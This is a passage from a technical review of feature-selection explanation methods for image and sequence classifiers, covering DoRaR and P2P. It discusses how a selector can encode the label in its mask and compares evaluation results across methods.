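When DoRaR selected 24 patches, the remaining patches contained almost nothing the classifier could use to recognise the digit. With four patches, where encoding is more likely, the remaining patches were about equally informative for all three methods, so the second test could hardly distinguish a good selection from a code. The accuracies from selected patches are not independent evidence either, because Qin and colleagues trained new generators for each method, and these generators can learn the method's code.

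A test with a known answer is more convincing. The researchers recorded 18 people performing a set sequence of mouse movements 2,437 times. In half of each person's recordings, they replaced 16 points of the last movement with straight segments. A classifier learned to spot the altered recordings with 99.78 per cent accuracy, and each method had to select 16 points that explained the classifier's decision. For DoRaR, 76.5 per cent of the selected points were in the altered part, compared with 25.4 per cent for REAL-X. VIBI's predictor was 97 per cent accurate, but none of the points its selector chose were in the altered part. SmoothGrad, which has no selector and averages the classifier's gradients over noisy copies of the input, reached 79.2 per cent. On digit images, however, it took about 170 times as long as DoRaR.

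### Hiding whole regions of an image

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, address a different weakness of masks on images. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that hiding most of them removes little information, so a classifier can be accurate with a mask from which a user would learn nothing. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on an evenly spaced 20 per cent of the pixels was 94.6 per cent accurate, against 95.8 per cent for whole images.

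Their method, P2P, divides each image into about 100 regions whose outlines follow the shapes in it, and the selector keeps or hides whole regions. P2P blacks out the hidden regions instead of filling them with plausible content, and it trains the selector and predictor jointly on masks that the predictor can easily recognise.

P2P reduces the pressure to encode. During training it picks a random limit for each image, between 5 and 100 per cent of the pixels, and penalises the selector only for exceeding it. If the limit is 40 per cent, a selector already within it gains nothing by cutting its selection to a single region. After training, P2P raises the limit step by step until the predictor reaches a chosen level of certainty about some class, such as 99 per cent. A predictor that had learned a code could also be this certain, so its certainty is not evidence that the selected regions themselves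 support the class.

The table compares methods on two sets of images. The first contains photographs from nine broad classes, with about 30 per cent of the pixels selected. The second contains images in which researchers pasted an object into an unrelated scene, with about 20 per cent selected. COMET, an earlier method, dims unimportant pixels instead of hiding them.

| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: selection inside object | Pasted objects: accuracy | Pasted objects: selection inside object |
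|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, random selection | 94.5% | 38.5% | 89.6% | 22.9% |
| REAL-X | 89.3% | 56.1% | 82.6% | 71.2% |
| COMET | 94.1% | 63.7% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| COMET with inverted mask | 94.3% | 24.2% | 89.6% | 28.3% |
| P2P | 94.4% | 69.3% | 88.9% | 83.0% |

The pasted objects are the better test because the scene around them contains no evidence about the label. P2P placed 83 per cent of its selection inside the object, which a code based on arbitrary regions would be unlikely to do. This evidence is still indirect. Because the regions follow outlines, the edge of a black area can show the shape of what it hides, and the predictor may recognise a cat from its silhouette.

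Vandenhirtz and Vogt also checked whether the predictions depend on the selected regions. They added the most important pixels to a black image and measured how soon the original prediction returned, which was quickly for P2P. They used P2P's own predictor and consider retraining unnecessary because it was already trained on images with black areas. But a selector that used a single region as a code for the prediction would also pass this test, because the prediction would return as soon as that region appeared. An evaluator trained on random selections of regions would test for encoding more directly.

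Pixels dimmed by a continuous mask look unimportant to a person, but a network can still use the differences in brightness. COMET's accuracy, for example, stayed the same when Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks, so that the supposedly important pixels were dim and the others bright.

Hide&Seek's masks are also continuous, but mixing in random values destroys information that dimming preserves. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as hidden, yet the predictor receives 40 per cent of its real value plus 60 per cent of a random one. If both values are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the mixture has the same sign as the real value about 69 per cent of the time. Developers can check how much a trained model relies on this leftover information by rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 and measuring the accuracy again.
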